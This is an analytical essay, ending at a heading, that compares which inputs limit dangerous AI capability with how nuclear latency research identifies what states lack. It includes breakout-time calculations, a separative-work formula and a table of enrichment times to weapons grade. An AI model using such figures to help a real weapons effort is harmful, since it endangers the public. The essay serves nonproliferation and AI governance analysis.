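# Compute, weights, knowledge or staff: what limits dangerous AI capability, and what nuclear latency research suggests

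## The four inputs and what it means for one of them to be limiting

Building and using a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) model takes four inputs: computing power, trained model weights, knowledge of methods, and skilled staff. Some models have, or may develop, dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause or enable large-scale harm, such as advanced cyberattack, help with biological weapons, or automated AI research. Governments and companies that want to slow the spread of these capabilities mostly try to make one of the four inputs harder to obtain. Whether that works depends on which input a developer is short of and how long the shortage lasts.

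Current policies reflect different guesses about which input is limiting. A government that restricts exports of advanced chips assumes that its rivals are short of compute (computing power). Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that states may use control over compute both to hold back rival states and to keep dangerous systems from malicious groups. A company that guards its weights against theft assumes that an attacker lacks the finished model. Firms that keep their methods secret assume that competitors cannot easily work them out. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. China's government has acted as though people were the scarce input. It has kept senior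 AI engineers from travelling abroad for fear that Western companies would poach them, according to the news report *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission to leave the country, even for a short trip.

A wrong guess about which input is limiting can leave an expensive control with little effect. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the models his company, Anthropic, released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, the standard unit of compute) to train. A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, took this as bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring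 large computing clusters, because a developer might reach a dangerous capability on a cluster too small to be monitored. Another commenter fairly replied that "most" doesn't rule out the strongest models having used more. This reduces the worry but doesn't remove it, because some of the models at or below 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier, the highest level of capability at the time.

### The inputs and how they combine

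Compute is the work that specialised chips do, usually thousands of them in one data centre. Training compute is used to produce a model, and inference compute is used to run it afterwards. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is the easiest input to govern. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can detect and count, sellers can refuse to supply them, and a handful of firms dominate key steps in making them, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share. This is a strong argument about what governments can control, but it does not settle whether compute is the input a particular developer lacks.

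Weights are the numbers that training produces. Together with the code that runs them, they make up the model. Producing them takes the other three inputs, but anyone who obtains a finished set can skip most of that work.

Algorithmic knowledge covers how to design a model, what data to train it on and how to run the training. Some of it is explicit knowledge, which people can write down and send, such as a paper, a recipe or a piece of code. The rest is tacit knowledge, the skill that people and teams hold and pass on through practice and contact. Staff apply both kinds, and because they also hold the tacit kind, the line between knowledge and staff is blurred. As a rough test, something counts as knowledge rather than staff if a developer could get it without hiring anybody.

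Sastry and colleagues divide the inputs slightly differently, into data, algorithms, compute and the human capital needed to combine them. For general-purpose models it makes sense to count data as part of algorithmic knowledge, because much of the raw text is public and the difficulty lies in choosing and cleaning it and in generating more. Pilz and colleagues judged in 2023 that data was not yet holding back such models, though they cited a forecast that good text could run short by 2026. For some specialised models, however, a scarce dataset may well be the main obstacle.

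Suppose a company wants a model that writes software. Its staff use their own knowledge and published research to choose the structure of the network, the training data and the length of training. They run the training on a large cluster, where the chips work through the data repeatedly, adjusting the weights a little each time. This stage uses most of the compute needed for development. In further rounds of training, the model practises tasks or learns from human feedback. The result is a file of weights. To use the model, the company loads the weights onto chips, and every answer uses some inference compute. It can run as many copies at once as its chips allow. Someone who copied the file would need chips to run it and a few competent engineers, but not the training cluster or most of the knowledge that went into the model.

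### Requirement, limiting input and slow input

People who say that AI "depends on" chips or talent may mean that the input is required, limiting or slow. A required input is one without which nothing works. The limiting input is the one where a small increase, with the others unchanged, would most shorten the time to a capability. The slow input is the one that takes longest to obtain. One input can be all three, but it need not be.

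Suppose a bakery has an order for 1,200 loaves and enough yeast for 2,000. Its three bakers can each prepare 10 loaves an hour, and its two ovens can each bake 30 loaves an hour. The ovens could handle 60 loaves an hour, but the bakers supply only 30, so the order takes 40 hours.

| Input | What the bakery has | Time for the order with one more unit | Wait for one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | Enough for 2,000 loaves | 40 hours (no change) | 1 day |
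| Bakers | 3, preparing 30 loaves an hour | 30 hours | 2 days |
| Ovens | 2, baking up to 60 loaves an hour | 40 hours (no change) | 12 weeks |

All three are requirements, and yeast is nothing more than that: without it there is no bread, but more of it would not help. Bakers are the limiting input, since a fourth cuts the job from 40 hours to 30. Ovens are the slow input, and for the moment that does not matter, because the bakery already has more oven than it can fill. (One oven is a much bigger thing than one packet of yeast, so a fairer comparison raises each input by the same percentage. Ten per cent more baker time still shortens the job, to a little over 36 hours, and ten per cent more of anything else still does nothing.)

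The limiting input changes as the bakery grows. With six bakers, it makes 60 loaves an hour and finishes in 20 hours, and a seventh baker would have nothing to do. Ovens are now the limiting input, and they are also slow to add, so the next improvement is 12 weeks away. Any claim about a limiting input therefore needs a date and a named actor.

Suppose a competitor wants to stop the bakery. Taking one oven would not reduce output, because the other can still bake the 30 loaves an hour that three bakers prepare. Taking both would stop production for up to 12 weeks, and taking the yeast would stop it for a day. So the input a developer would benefit most from having more of is not always the one whose loss would hurt it most. Someone who wants to deny a capability should look for something the target needs, has little of to spare, and cannot replace quickly. This matters for AI because most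 of the policies above work by taking inputs away.

Economics has a similar idea. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) asks which reforms a poor country should try first when it cannot do everything. It assigns each distortion in the economy a number, λ, for the direct gain from relaxing that distortion slightly. Where a constraint does not bind, λ is zero. The paper advises governments to find the constraints with the largest λ, which may not be the largest distortions. For example, a country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily, yet removing the tax could have a "minuscule effect" on growth if the economy lacks investment demand. The paper also warns that constraints interact, so easing one can make another better or worse. Something similar should hold for AI, where a delivery of chips is more useful to a developer whose engineers can keep a big cluster running.

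The bakery example is too simple in one respect. Extra bakers cannot replace an oven, but AI inputs can partly substitute for one another. Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as *p* = *f*(*b*), where *b* is the training compute and *f* represents the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms give the same *p* from a smaller *b*, so a developer short of chips but with the right knowledge can make up some of the difference. Substitution has limits, however. They also caution that a large stock of compute does not guarantee a powerful model, because training at scale is a hard engineering problem that needs talented people. In practice, a little more of any of several inputs will usually help, and the useful question is which would help most.

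### Reaching the frontier, matching it later, and running someone else's model

The limiting input also depends on the actor's goal. A company that wants to reach the frontier first must find the methods itself and usually pay for very large training runs, so compute, unpublished knowledge and staff could each be the limiting input. Matching an old frontier later is easier in each of these respects, because others have shown that it is possible, some of the methods have leaked, and the compute needed for a given level of performance falls over time.

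Pilz and colleagues explain why these two tasks differ. Every gain in efficiency, whether from cheaper chips or better algorithms, has what they call an access effect, which lets more actors afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which gives every actor more performance for the same money. If a dangerous capability appears above a certain level of performance, the biggest spender reaches that level first, a firm with a moderate budget reaches it later, and eventually an individual does. By then, the biggest spender has moved well ahead.

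This account assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone shares equally in efficiency gains, and that people can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax all three assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and kept their best methods private, both of which widen the gap. Some dangers also do not require a frontier model. The protein-structure model AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI's GPT-3 took the same year, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that similar specialised biological tools could matter for weapons development.

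The third assumption fails most completely, because most people who use a powerful model did not train it. They may have hosted access, where the developer runs the model on its own machines and can refuse harmful requests or close accounts. They may download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may have, after which the developer cannot control its use. Or they may steal the weights, which Pilz and colleagues consider a realistic aim for states, competitors and major terrorist groups. A user with hosted access needs the developer's permission but almost none of the four inputs. Someone with a downloaded or stolen copy needs inference compute instead of the training inputs. How much this limits them will depend on scale. A few queries need little compute, but Epoch AI's *AI scaling* pages noted in May 2026 that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write,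 appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one, falls somewhere between matching a model and running it.

### The steps of a nuclear programme

Analysts of nuclear proliferation have long faced a similar problem. They have had to judge from outside whether a state lacks the material for a bomb or the skill to make one.

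A state that wants a nuclear weapon must first obtain fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. An appendix to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, describes the two industrial routes to it. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in natural uranium. Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from fuel that has been through a reactor. Both also serve civil nuclear power, and any state with a civil nuclear industry has some capability to produce material that weapons could use. The state must then design a weapon and turn the material into a working device, a stage officials call weaponization, and it needs an aircraft or missile to deliver the weapon. Carlson (2022) describes the difficulty of developing enrichment and reprocessing as a major obstacle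 to proliferation.

Nuclear latency is how quickly a state without nuclear weapons could make one if it decided to. Some writers use the term more narrowly, to mean having enrichment or reprocessing plants, but a measure of time is closer to what people worry about, and it comes in degrees. Latency does not imply an intention to build a bomb. RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, counts Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as latent states without that intention. NSSPI, a nuclear security centre at Texas A&M University, set out to estimate latency across all the possible paths to a weapon and to identify which acquisitions would shorten the time most, which is almost the same as looking for the limiting input.

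Iran's limiting input changed within a decade. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) distinguishes weaponization time from breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough fissile material for one weapon from its existing stock and plants. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, breakout time was at least a year. US intelligence put weaponization at about a year too, and because Iran could work on both at once, the total was also about a year. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran installed more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and built up its stock. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put breakout time at "probably less than one week".

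Officials still estimated in 2022 that weaponization would take about a year, although in 2023 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff spoke of "several months" without giving his assumptions. By either estimate, more centrifuges could no longer bring a first weapon noticeably closer, while progress on design could. Iran still needed fissile material, but weaponization had become the limiting step. Israeli and US airstrikes in June 2025 and February 2026 have since made both the enrichment and weaponization timelines uncertain, and international inspectors have not been able to visit the damaged plants.

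## How nuclear latency research identifies the missing input

American officials gave separate estimates for Iran's fissile material and its weapon design, so outsiders could see which of the two was holding the country back. For most countries nobody publishes such estimates, and researchers have to infer what a state lacks. Over the decades they have scored countries' industries, counted their nuclear plants, timed the steps to a weapon and fitted statistical models. Their results disagree widely, mostly because they measured different things.

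### Scoring a country's industry

In *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1984), Stephen Meyer tried to list the countries able to make nuclear weapons, whether or not they were trying to. He chose ten technical and economic indicators, some of them proxies for things that national statistics don't record, such as the number and quality of a country's explosives experts. A country that manufactured cars, or that assembled them and also made radios or television sets, counted as having explosives and electronics specialists. A country that had run a research reactor for three years counted as having nuclear engineers. By this test, 34 countries had the capability in 1982, according to Sagan's *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (2010), a critical review of the field.

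Richard Stoll extended Meyer's data and counted 48 countries in 1992, but he also changed a rule. Meyer had required uranium deposits on a country's own territory. Stoll dropped this requirement for years after 1970, citing the "ease with which any country may purchase a supply of uranium" (quoted in McKinney 2019, *Reactive Latency*). The two totals are therefore not comparable. Some of the 14 extra countries may have industrialised in the meantime, while others may have passed only because the test was easier.

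Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke revised the list again in 2007. They removed three indicators as "too easily available to be thresholds" and restored a looser uranium requirement. That left seven indicators worth one point each, and a country with all seven had full latency.

| What the researchers wanted to measure | Meyer and Stoll's proxy | Jo and Gartzke's proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Access to uranium | Known deposits (Meyer); assumed for every country (Stoll) | Known deposits, or uranium already produced |
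| Nuclear engineers, physicists and chemists | Three years of running a research reactor | The same |
| Explosives and electronics specialists | Making cars, or assembling them and making radios or televisions | Making or assembling cars, and making radios or televisions |
| Chemical engineers | Making nitric or sulfuric acid | The same |
| Nitric acid capacity | Making nitric acid, or sulfuric acid and nitrogen fertiliser | The same |
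| Metallurgists | Making crude steel | Making crude steel or aluminium |
| Electricity | 200 megawatts of capacity | The same, or an equivalent in oil |
| Mining, steel and construction workers | Mining employment, steel and cement output | Dropped |

These totals mattered for policy. Jacques Hymans, who studies why leaders want the bomb, took Stoll's data as evidence of a "yawning gap" between the many states that could build a weapon and the few that had. He concluded that controls on the supply of nuclear technology were losing their usefulness. Jo and Gartzke likewise thought that opponents of proliferation had placed too much faith in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Both conclusions depend on the totals being right. If dozens of states could build a bomb, a shortage of material is not what stops them, and restricting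 material achieves little.

### Sagan's criticism

Sagan tested the indices against countries whose nuclear programmes are known, and they did badly. Stoll's model did not count North Korea as capable in 1992, although international inspectors had found that it removed fuel containing plutonium from its Yongbyon reactor in 1989, 1990 and 1991. In Jo and Gartzke's data for 2001, five years before North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, the country scored four out of seven because it was recorded as lacking chemical engineers, nitric acid capacity and explosives specialists. Trinidad and Tobago scored five, lacking only uranium and experience with a research reactor.

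South Africa fits the index just as poorly. It built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s and later dismantled them, and in 2002 it still held 450 to 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium under inspection. Yet Jo and Gartzke's data score it short of full latency, for lack of chemical engineers and nitric acid, and below Egypt, which had two research reactors.

Part of the trouble is that national statistics are a weak guide to what a determined government can gather in one place. A poor state may have few chemical engineers and still have enough for a single plant, which explains how the indices could miss North Korea. The indices also overrated some states. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, point out that Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela all got full marks for 2001, though none of them could make fissile material. Neither Meyer nor his successors had included enriched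 uranium or separated plutonium among the indicators. Stoll may well have been right that natural uranium was easy to buy, but a uranium bomb needs enriched uranium.

Adding up points made the omission worse because it treated the inputs as interchangeable, so steel and electricity could outweigh the lack of a reactor. But some of these inputs are requirements, and more steel cannot make up for missing plutonium.

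Public debate also left out the need for fissile material. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, said that by some estimates 40 or more countries knew how to produce nuclear weapons, and that the danger arose "if they have the required fissile material". The following year Greenpeace cited him as admitting that 35 to 40 countries could build weapons within several months.

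Sagan's explanation is that the political scientists had confused self-sufficiency with latency. Self-sufficiency is how independently a state could pursue a long weapons programme with its own industry and resources, while latency is how quickly it could build a weapon from its current position. An industrial index gives some indication of self-sufficiency, but Sagan notes that no nuclear-armed state has ever been self-sufficient. Even the United States and the Soviet Union relied on foreign scientists, and the Soviet Union also used spies. So the indices estimated how a state might do without the outside help that every nuclear-armed state has had.

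The measure of knowledge was even weaker. Jo and Gartzke wanted to know whether the spread of bomb-making knowledge had encouraged proliferation, but they had no data on it, so they used the logarithm of the number of years since 1938. That variable rises every year for every country, whatever anyone has learned, so it cannot separate the spread of knowledge from other changes over the period.

Sagan doubts that any general score could work, and calls the idea a "chimera". States with the same technical starting point will take different amounts of time to get a bomb, because they differ in urgency, competence and what they are trying to build. Outside observers often say that Japan could make a bomb in six months to a year. An internal Japanese government study reportedly put it at three to five years, because its planners had in mind a different weapon, a warhead small enough for a missile,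 along with a new reactor and a larger reprocessing plant.

This argument is convincing against a single ranking of all countries, but less so against a narrower estimate for a specific state, starting point and weapon. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, raises a different objection. Ford, a former US official, argues that almost any reasonably sophisticated country could build a weapon if it really wanted to, that enrichment and reprocessing are becoming easier to obtain and hide, and that prevention now depends mainly on influencing political decisions. If that is correct, Hymans reached a sound conclusion from poor data. But Ford sets no time limit, and whether a country needs one year or fifteen matters greatly to anyone trying to influence its decisions.

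### Counting the plants that make fissile material

Fuhrmann and Tkach took up Sagan's advice and counted enrichment and reprocessing plants directly. They began with the 69 countries that had built a research reactor, reasoning that a country without one was unlikely to attempt anything harder. They searched trade journals, IAEA records and other sources for each country, and accepted a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it. The published article covers 241 plants built between 1939 and 2012, and version 1.2 of the dataset lists 253. Thirty-one countries had enrichment or reprocessing capability at some time, and ten of them went on to build nuclear weapons.

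The count removes the strangest results, since it includes North Korea and excludes Trinidad and Colombia. The dataset also accounts for scale by labelling each plant as laboratory, pilot or commercial. About 40 per cent are laboratories, some of which produced very little. The number of latent states depends heavily on how large a plant must be to count. A stricter definition that Fuhrmann and Tkach discuss, limited to large production plants in states without nuclear weapons, leaves only Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands.

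A plant count shows which states can make fissile material, but not which can design a weapon. The dataset records whether a plant was military, secret, under inspection or built with foreign help, but nothing about the people needed to turn its output into a bomb. It also doesn't explain why a country has no plant, which may be for lack of money, engineers, a supplier or interest. Of the 31 countries, 27 had foreign help with at least one plant. A plant is the product of other inputs, so a state that bought one ready-made may have much less skill than the count suggests. The count may also miss secret plants, although the media have a fairly good record of eventually finding them.

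### Timing the steps

Another group of researchers, mostly with a technical background, asked Sagan's question directly and estimated how long a weapon would take. *Swords from Plowshares* (1977), by Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues, sorted states without nuclear weapons by what they already had:

| What the state already had in 1977 | Examples | Estimated time to a first bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced nuclear industry and access to fissile material | Japan, West Germany, Canada, Sweden | 1 year |
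| A reactor, but no fissile material outside its fuel | Pakistan, South Korea, Brazil, Iran | 4 years |
| No nuclear industry | All other states | At least 6 years |

The differences between the rows show how much time each input saved. Access to fissile material saved about three years, and a reactor saved at least two more. No industrial index can provide such estimates.

Wohlstetter's team based its rough estimates on American experience, and so assumed that a country such as Pakistan would work with the competence and urgency of the United States. The team also assumed that a state could finish every stage of weapon-making while it was still building its reprocessing plant, even though it would have no plutonium to turn into metal until the plant was running. In 2006, Robert Harney and colleagues made a much more detailed estimate by breaking a first uranium weapon project into 196 tasks.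 They calculated that, starting from a supply of uranium ore concentrate, making six weapons would take about six and a half years at a normal pace and five in a rush. Sagan thinks a poorly run state would be slower than Harney's team supposed, but a state in a hurry might be faster because it could skip steps such as the 40 weeks they allowed for finalising the design.

A 2005 study by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an American government laboratory, avoids relying on one country by using historical records of many states' attempts, including the ones that failed. Of the 18 countries that had taken an interest in centrifuge enrichment, seven had produced material, after an average of 14 years. For reprocessing, 13 of 19 had succeeded, after an average of 10 years. Fourteen had looked at laser enrichment, and none had produced any material.

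These figures are useful because they include the failures, and a list of successes alone cannot show whether an input was enough. The averages are less useful because they mix rich industrial states with poor ones. Sagan adds that exporters have tightened their controls over the years, so late starters face obstacles that early ones did not.

Sweeney's *Nuclear Weapons Latency* (2014), a dissertation from the Texas A&M project, turned the timing approach into a simulation. The user maps the steps to a deliverable weapon as a network, in which each step can start only when the steps it depends on have finished. The computer picks a random duration for each step from a plausible range, calculates when the last step ends, and repeats this many times. The average of the resulting completion times is the state's latency. The method assumes that the state has decided to build a weapon, and that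 the analyst knows the possible routes and can estimate how long each step takes.

An analyst looks for the limiting input by shortening one step, holding the others fixed, and measuring how much earlier the project would finish. Sweeney found that any one of three new fuel plants would shorten South Korea's time to a bomb, and that a commercial enrichment plant would shorten it most. In the analysis of Pakistan, A. Q. Khan, the scientist who brought centrifuge designs to the country, changed its route to a bomb but may have saved it very little time. Someone who counted only the inputs Pakistan acquired would have credited him with saving much more.

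The model's weak point is that its durations are guesses. Sweeney checked it against the American, Pakistani and South African programmes, but all three succeeded. The simulation also starts from a decision to build and a list of workable routes, so it is little help in understanding programmes that never finished.

### Estimating proficiency statistically

Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, returned to the indicators and asked how much each one tells us. Earlier indices gave every indicator the same weight and ignored measurement error. Smith and Spaniel instead used item response theory, a method that examiners use to score tests. An examiner cannot observe a pupil's ability directly but can observe which questions the pupil gets right, and some questions reveal more than others. In a common version of the method, the probability that country *i* has indicator *j* is

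P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the country's underlying proficiency, *b* is how hard the indicator is to achieve, and *a* is how sharply it separates strong countries from weak ones. The computer finds the values that best fit all the data at once. An indicator that nearly everyone has, such as steel production, will barely affect the ranking, while one that only advanced states have will count for a lot.

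This improves on adding up points, and the estimates have a margin of error, so a researcher can see when two countries are too close to rank. But each country still gets a single number. A state with plutonium and poor designers could get the same score as one with good designers and no plutonium, and the score would not show what either was missing.

### Breakout time as a stock and a rate

The official estimates for Iran avoid this problem by describing one input at a time. Breakout time covers only fissile material, and it depends on how much enriched uranium the state already has and how fast its centrifuges can enrich more.

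Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, a measure of the effort that goes into sorting uranium-235 from the rest. To produce *P* kilograms of product from *F* kilograms of feed, leaving *W* kilograms of waste, takes

work = *P*·V(*p*) + *W*·V(*w*) − *F*·V(*f*), with V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*))

where *p*, *w* and *f* are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The negative term matters most here. Feed that somebody has already enriched has work stored in it, which the plant does not have to repeat.

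The table applies the formula to one weapon's worth of material, taken as 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the IAEA's benchmark) in uranium enriched to 90 per cent. The plant is hypothetical and has a capacity of 5,400 separative work units a year.

| Starting material | Amount needed | Work left to do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7% uranium-235) | 6,100 kg | 5,400 units | 12 months |
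| Enriched to 3.5% | 890 kg | 1,500 units | 100 days |
| Enriched to 20% | 146 kg | 290 units | 20 days |
| Enriched to 60% | 49 kg | 62 units | 4 days |

The same centrifuges need a year in one case and four days in another. These times are lower limits, because a real plant would also need time to rearrange its centrifuges. The waste in the four cases contains 0.3, 0.7, 3.5 and 20 per cent uranium-235. Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes almost 99 per cent of the work needed to reach bomb grade.

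Official estimates of Iran's breakout time followed this pattern. In April 2015, when Iran had a large stock of low-enriched uranium, the White House put its breakout time at two to three months. Under the agreement reached that July, Iran shut down about half of the centrifuges it was running and could keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, well short of one weapon's worth. These limits raised the estimate to at least a year. It later fell to under a week, partly because Iran had more centrifuges, but also because it had accumulated uranium enriched to 60 per cent, for which most of the enrichment work was already done.

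### What the strikes on Iran destroyed and what they left

Israeli and American strikes have affected the two quantities very unevenly. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the 12-day campaign of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's known enrichment plants. Further strikes followed in the war that began in 2026. By August, officials and experts were saying that the fighting might have slowed the programme but had not stopped it, according to *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran’s Nuclear Program. Here’s Where That Stands* (Jakes, 2026).

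Much of the stock may have survived. The IAEA last estimated it at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, most of it stored near Isfahan. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten weapons at 25 kilograms each, or somewhat fewer after processing losses, which agrees with Jakes's figure of nine or ten bombs. But the estimate is for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) notes that the agency cannot establish the stock's present size, composition or location.

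The plant that nobody has inspected is also at Isfahan. Iran declared it to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day. In a confidential November 2026 report seen by Reuters, the agency said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is inside a tunnel network that the 2025 strikes targeted. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reported in September that there is also concern about Pickaxe Mountain, which President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran to let inspectors back into the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). In the previous quarter, the agency's only inspections in Iran were at the undamaged Bushehr power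 station, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

Even a small surviving plant, with a twentieth of the capacity assumed in the table, would let Iran enrich one weapon's worth from its 60 per cent stock in under three months. If Iran has such a plant and can reach the stock, making the weapon is probably still the slower step, as it was before the strikes. If it has neither a plant nor access to the stock, it once again lacks fissile material. Inspectors could find out which is true, but they currently have no access.

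### Four comparisons

These methods rest on a few comparisons that anyone can make for any technology, whether the input is plutonium or computer chips.

Researchers can ask whether any state succeeded without the input, since a single clear case shows that it is not required. North Korea built a bomb without the car and television industries that the indices included, but no state has built one without fissile material. Researchers also have to check that the successful state lacked the input itself and not just its proxy. North Korea, for example, plainly had some people who understood explosives, even without those industries.

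Cases where a country had plenty of an input and still failed show that something else was missing. In the PNNL study, 11 of the 18 countries that took an interest in centrifuges never produced material with them. Those that lost interest need to be set aside, because a government that stops trying reveals little about what it lacked. The same caution applies to the 21 countries that had enrichment or reprocessing plants but no bomb, since several, such as the Netherlands, never seem to have wanted one. The failures among states that did try point to organisation and tacit knowledge as the missing inputs.

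One way to identify the missing input is to measure how long a state took to succeed once it had a particular input. If a weapon follows soon after the fissile material arrives, the material was probably the last thing missing. If years pass, the state also lacked something else or was in no hurry. These times can be compared only if they are measured to the same end point, as the two estimates for Japan show.

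Cases where an input was taken away are the closest thing to an experiment. The best example is the 2015 agreement with Iran, because inspectors were there to measure the result. Iran's breakout time lengthened when it lost uranium and centrifuges, and shortened when it built them up again. If removing an input has little effect, as with one of the bakery's two ovens, that input is not a useful one to restrict. The strikes of 2025 and 2026 removed far more equipment than the agreement did, but nobody outside Iran can say how much they lengthened breakout time, because there are no inspectors at the damaged sites.

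## Know-how, organisation and cheaper enrichment in nuclear programmes

Fissile material has been the main obstacle for most states that wanted a nuclear weapon, but not the only one. Some states began with a detailed description of a working bomb and still needed years to build their own, and others gave up after decades of work. Scholars who study these cases mostly blame missing skills or bad management. Their critics think the technical obstacles are now small, largely because the gas centrifuge made enrichment much cheaper.

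### Copying a bomb that already worked

When American physicists planned the Los Alamos laboratory in 1942, they expected the design of an atomic bomb to be a small job. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the director, thought three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan included 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join because he thought the only real difficulty was producing the plutonium. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

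In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that the physicists building the atomic bomb had overlooked tacit knowledge. By the spring of 1943 the physicists had most of the physics, but they did not yet know how to purify, shape and assemble materials that nobody had worked with before. Finding out took a large organisation with many different trades. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare this kind of skill to riding a bicycle in a newspaper article from the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Most people can ride one, but hardly anyone can explain how, and nobody teaches a child to do it with written instructions.

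Their historical evidence comes from programmes that inherited part of the Los Alamos work. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the study in *Knowing Machines*, and the table draws on it.

| Programme | What it had from others at the start | Time to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | British studies arguing that a bomb was feasible, but no proof | 3 years |
| Soviet Union | A detailed description of the American bomb, from the spy Klaus Fuchs | 4 years |
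| Britain | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote largely from memory | 5 years |
| France | Scientists who had helped to produce fissile material in the war, but none who had designed weapons | 5 years |
| China | Soviet training and a reactor, but very little on weapons | 9 years |

No later programme beat the Manhattan Project. The British case is the most telling, because Britain had scientists who had worked in many of the Los Alamos divisions as well as the papers. They hoped to skip what one of them called the laborious part. But none of them had done every job, their experience of handling plutonium was patchy, and they had to repeat experiments because the numerical results had stayed in America. They wanted to copy the American bomb exactly but ended up changing the design twice. An early plan had envisaged a research establishment of fewer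 than 400 people for all of atomic energy, including reactors. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons.

Pakistan reportedly received the design of a bomb that China had already tested. American officials said the Pakistanis still took several years to master it, and one official said that having a design doesn't guarantee that the first attempt will work.

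The times in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Each of these states was building reactors or enrichment plants while it worked on the weapon, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody can tell how long the weapon would have taken alone. The Soviet Union had to create a nuclear industry in a country wrecked by war, which might explain why it took four years even if it had no shortage of skill. The British difficulties are better evidence, because the British understood the principles of a bomb that had worked and were delayed mostly by making the parts.

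Modern weapons designers at the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories gave similar testimony, telling MacKenzie and Spinardi emphatically that computer programs had not replaced human judgement. The programs leave out parts of the physics, and designers thought a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 per cent of it. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, adds that an excellent astrophysicist needs about ten years to become a capable designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such people at the height of the Cold War. Most of the designers interviewed opposed a test ban, which gave them a motive to say that judgement depends on testing. However, the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge.

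MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that the world could, in a limited sense, uninvent the bomb. If design work stopped and the last designers retired without successors, a later programme would have to reinvent much of what they knew. So a state can lose this knowledge by not using it.

Their own evidence also shows the argument's limits. The Soviet Union, France and China all succeeded without much personal contact with anyone who had built a bomb, so a state with enough staff and time can develop the skills itself. Of the four states that developed a hydrogen bomb after the United States, three moved from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb faster than the Americans had. Later programmes could also buy equipment that earlier ones had to invent, although Iraq bought a good deal of it and still needed time to learn to use it. MacKenzie and Spinardi don't rule out that a group willing to take short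 cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly. Dennis seems right to conclude that a lack of know-how makes a programme slower, costlier and more likely to fail early on, but is unlikely to stop it.

States usually get this know-how by training their own people. Successful programmes almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They sent their own scientists to foreign laboratories, often as part of a civil energy programme, and then brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories, for example, had trained at the Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. After 1991 Western governments feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would move to countries that wanted a bomb, but Carrigan (2007) points out in *Learning to build the bomb* that this exodus never happened. Carrigan criticises governments for watching for experts leaving Russia while paying little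 attention to the students arriving there, who by 2003 included hundreds of Iranians.

### The Nth Country Experiment

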